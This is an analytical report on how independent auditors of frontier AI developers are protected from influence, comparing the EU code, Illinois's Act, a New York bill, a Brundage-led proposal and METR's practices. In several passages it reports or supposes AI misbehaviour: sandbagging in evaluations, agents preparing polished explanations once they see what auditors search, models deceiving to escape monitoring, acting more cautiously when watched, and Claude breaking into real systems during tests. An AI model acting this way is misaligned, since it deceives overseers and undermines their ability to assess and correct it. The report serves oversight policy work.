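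Unlike most older rules, the code also covers influence from the audited system itself. Even if no manager has ordered any deception, an evaluation team is to minimize the risk of "model deception during model evaluations", such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

The code lists AI manipulation of "high-stakes decision-makers" among the risks that developers must assess, but its conditions for outside evaluators do not mention it. This omission is odd, because an evaluator judging whether a powerful model is safe to release is surely such a decision-maker.

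A developer can also go without an outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, the developer only has to take the extra uncertainty into account.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois has gone further than a voluntary code with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). From 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their revenue is above $500 million. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described SB 315 as the only US AI law that required third-party audits. Under the earlier laws in California and New York, developers need only describe how they use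 third parties, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer may not hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". Payment may not depend on the audit's results. The auditor's report must list the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they have, and the lead auditor must sign it.

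The Act does not define "financial interest", but the phrase might cover alliances and exclude ordinary purchases, as the SEC's rule on business relationships does. The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may bring in some of the accounting profession's independence rules. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* criticizes the Act for creating no license, registry or disciplinary board, so nobody is responsible for deciding which of those rules apply.

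Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, but to protect its secrets, the developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't take files away will probably have to search them with software the developer provides, and the Act does not forbid the developer to record those searches. If AI agents managed the files, they could see that an auditor was searching for failed safety tests and have a polished explanation ready the next day. The security rules may be necessary, but they make it easier to influence auditors through software.

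The Act does limit persuasion by barring a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. The ban is not limited to public statements, so it should cover what the developer tells an auditor. It applies to the company and does not mention a human speaker. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If an AI agent misled an auditor without anyone's knowledge, the company could argue good faith, but it would also have to show that relying on the agent was reasonable.

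Another provision requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring. Its definition of these cases does not cover a model that deceives only the outside auditor.

After the audit, the developer publishes the report with its own redactions and sends the same redacted version to the state. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report.

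A bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would deal with this better. State officials could read the unredacted report on request. The auditor would check whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and would itself publish the summary.

The bill also has an unusual way of dealing with channels of influence its drafters did not foresee, which is to have a state office set the conditions for auditors' independence and review its regulations every year. From 2029, developers could hire only auditors accredited by that office. The bill gives one example of a condition, a ban on auditors' employees taking jobs with a developer for some time after they leave the auditor. The office could also forbid auditors to use the developer's own model, but the bill would not require it to.

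Under both the law and the bill, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. A developer with a vague framework can therefore pass an honest audit, no matter how independent the auditor is.

### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much fuller system. Several of its more than 40 authors work for organizations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the field's growth. The proposal is still stricter on auditors than any of the official texts.

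Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors be barred from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. They also propose cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. They accept that the pool of experts is too small for a complete ban, so a recent employee could still work on a narrow technical part of an audit.

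Audit firms would have to avoid depending on one client for a material share of their revenue. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the 10% or 15% limits used elsewhere would work, and arithmetic supports their doubt. A firm that audited only leading AI developers, all paying the same, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its revenue. If the EU's chairs are right that there are five to 15 such companies, one firm might have to audit roughly half the industry or more. Brundage and colleagues would prefer to stop developers paying their auditors directly, and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

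The proposal is strongest in guarding against developers who show auditors only selected evidence. Auditors would draw random samples from the developer's logs and compare its private documents with its public ones. They would also check its records of computing use, because heavy unexplained use might mean that the developer had trained a model without showing them. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst. These checks belong to the highest levels of assurance, which Brundage and colleagues say are not yet feasible.

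The developer could answer draft findings only at set points, and the auditor would document those answers. Similar limits might protect an AI overseer. The proposal would also legally protect auditors who act in good faith, which would make lawsuits a less effective threat.

The proposal is less consistent about software. Tests would run in environments where the developer could not watch or influence them. But Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could give the auditor summaries of material too secret to share. They don't specify whose system it would be. If it were the developer's, the auditor would be relying on the audited company's model to pick out what mattered in documents the auditor could not open.

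### Rules against channels

In the table, "covered" means that a text has a rule aimed at the channel. "Partly" means that the rule is limited or that a general phrase could reasonably include the channel. A power to write rules later counts only if the text names the channel. The marks apply only to the provisions discussed here, so another law may apply where a channel is marked "absent".

| Channel | EU code | Illinois Act | New York bill | Brundage and colleagues |
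|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Partly | Covered | Covered until 2029 | Covered |
| Fees | Partly | Partly | Partly | Covered |
| Future jobs | Partly | Partly | Partly | Covered |
| Familiarity | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Supplied software | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Control of evidence | Partly | Partly | Partly | Covered at the highest levels |
| Persuasion | Absent | Partly | Absent | Partly |
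| Sheer volume | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Pressure and threats | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |

The three official texts address the newer channels of influence, but mostly in general phrases, while their rules on ownership and pay are specific. None of the three requires auditors to rotate, which is surprising in a field where a few evaluators deal repeatedly with a few developers.

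The "partly" for volume in the EU column is generous, since it rests on the code's promise of enough time and staff. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. Ten people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would read 96,000 in 20 business days, or about one in 5,000. Anthropic filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. An outside evaluator would need similar help, and the developer may allow only its own model to read records this sensitive.

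### How evaluators protect themselves

Some evaluators have adopted their own independence rules without waiting for legislation. METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's July incident, is funded mainly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of the leading developers make or direct. These rules largely prevent developers from influencing METR through fees, and they are stricter than anything in the official texts.

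METR accepts free use of developers' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Free use for evaluations is not a gift, because an evaluator needs access to the model just as a bank examiner needs access to loan files. Free use for general engineering is closer to the payments in kind that fee limits miss, and it could also let a developer's model influence the tools that METR later uses to judge that developer. METR discloses the arrangement, which is more than most auditors do for their software. It could also publish the tokens' market value and which models helped build each evaluation.

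METR promises in the public summary of its policy to reduce its staff's conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in the relevant report. The summary does not mention a cooling-off period.

METR also has a policy for protecting developers' secrets. It sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to small groups inside the organization (METR, February 2026). The policy probably helps METR obtain access, but it means fewer colleagues can question a conclusion.

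By contrast, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from another evaluator, Apollo Research, argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. This argument has some merit, because the Gujarat auditors could not take honest measurements at the price they were paid. Donations can solve that problem for one nonprofit, but perhaps not for a whole industry of annual audits.

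### Dependence on access

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's models and documents. The developer can decide what to show, for how long, and whether to invite the evaluator back. In the earlier inequality, *L* would be the value of future access and *t* the chance that an honest report would end that access. The Illinois Act requires a developer to have an auditor every year but not to keep the same one, so it does little to reduce *t*.

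In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the claim in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

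Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had included in the internal version but left out of the public one made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

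春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that on October 15 Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has. The six also received company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

The first results appeared on November 5. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to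 withhold information that could help its competitors.

METR published everything it wrote when it had seen one document, but much less of its evidence when it had seen far more. The subject explains part of the difference, since the speed of a company's research is more commercially sensitive than its safety argument. But auditors with better access will often publish less of their evidence, because the most useful evidence tends to be secret.

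METR had negotiated two rights that limit the harm from redactions. It could reveal that Anthropic had made them, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how far they have to trust METR. They cannot check its reasoning, but a state official could under a rule like New York's.

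### Is it better to work closely with the developer?

Supporters of close cooperation argue that an outsider who keeps a proper distance from a company learns only what it publishes. METR's reviews support this argument. Non-public material seems to have made METR more critical in both its October and November reviews. METR had also used such material in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that the earlier, February edition of Anthropic's report did not adequately support its case.

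Cooperation can also help the company find problems it had missed. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The outside request made Anthropic look again, much as a coming successor made the Argentine loan officers more honest. However, METR could hardly have known that the search had missed those transcripts if Anthropic had not told it.

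Critics worry that working closely with a developer weakens auditors' independence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects auditors with a badge and a desk to join the staff for drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it is difficult to get that access without some closeness.

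Models may also behave differently for an evaluator who works inside the company. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who uses a company account could see slightly better behavior than the public gets. Evaluators should therefore run some tests through ordinary accounts that nobody can link to them.

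The case for closeness is currently stronger. Access has revealed something important in several documented cases, and METR's published conclusions have not obviously softened. The lack of obvious softening is weak evidence, because a finding that an evaluator decided not to write down would leave no trace. The six people with desks at Anthropic have also been there only since October, so they have had little time to form friendships.

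The two sides' advice can be combined if others besides the people who work inside the company also reach a verdict. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could check auditors by having another auditor with equivalent access repeat their work. The second auditor would need its own sample of the developer's records and different software from the first.
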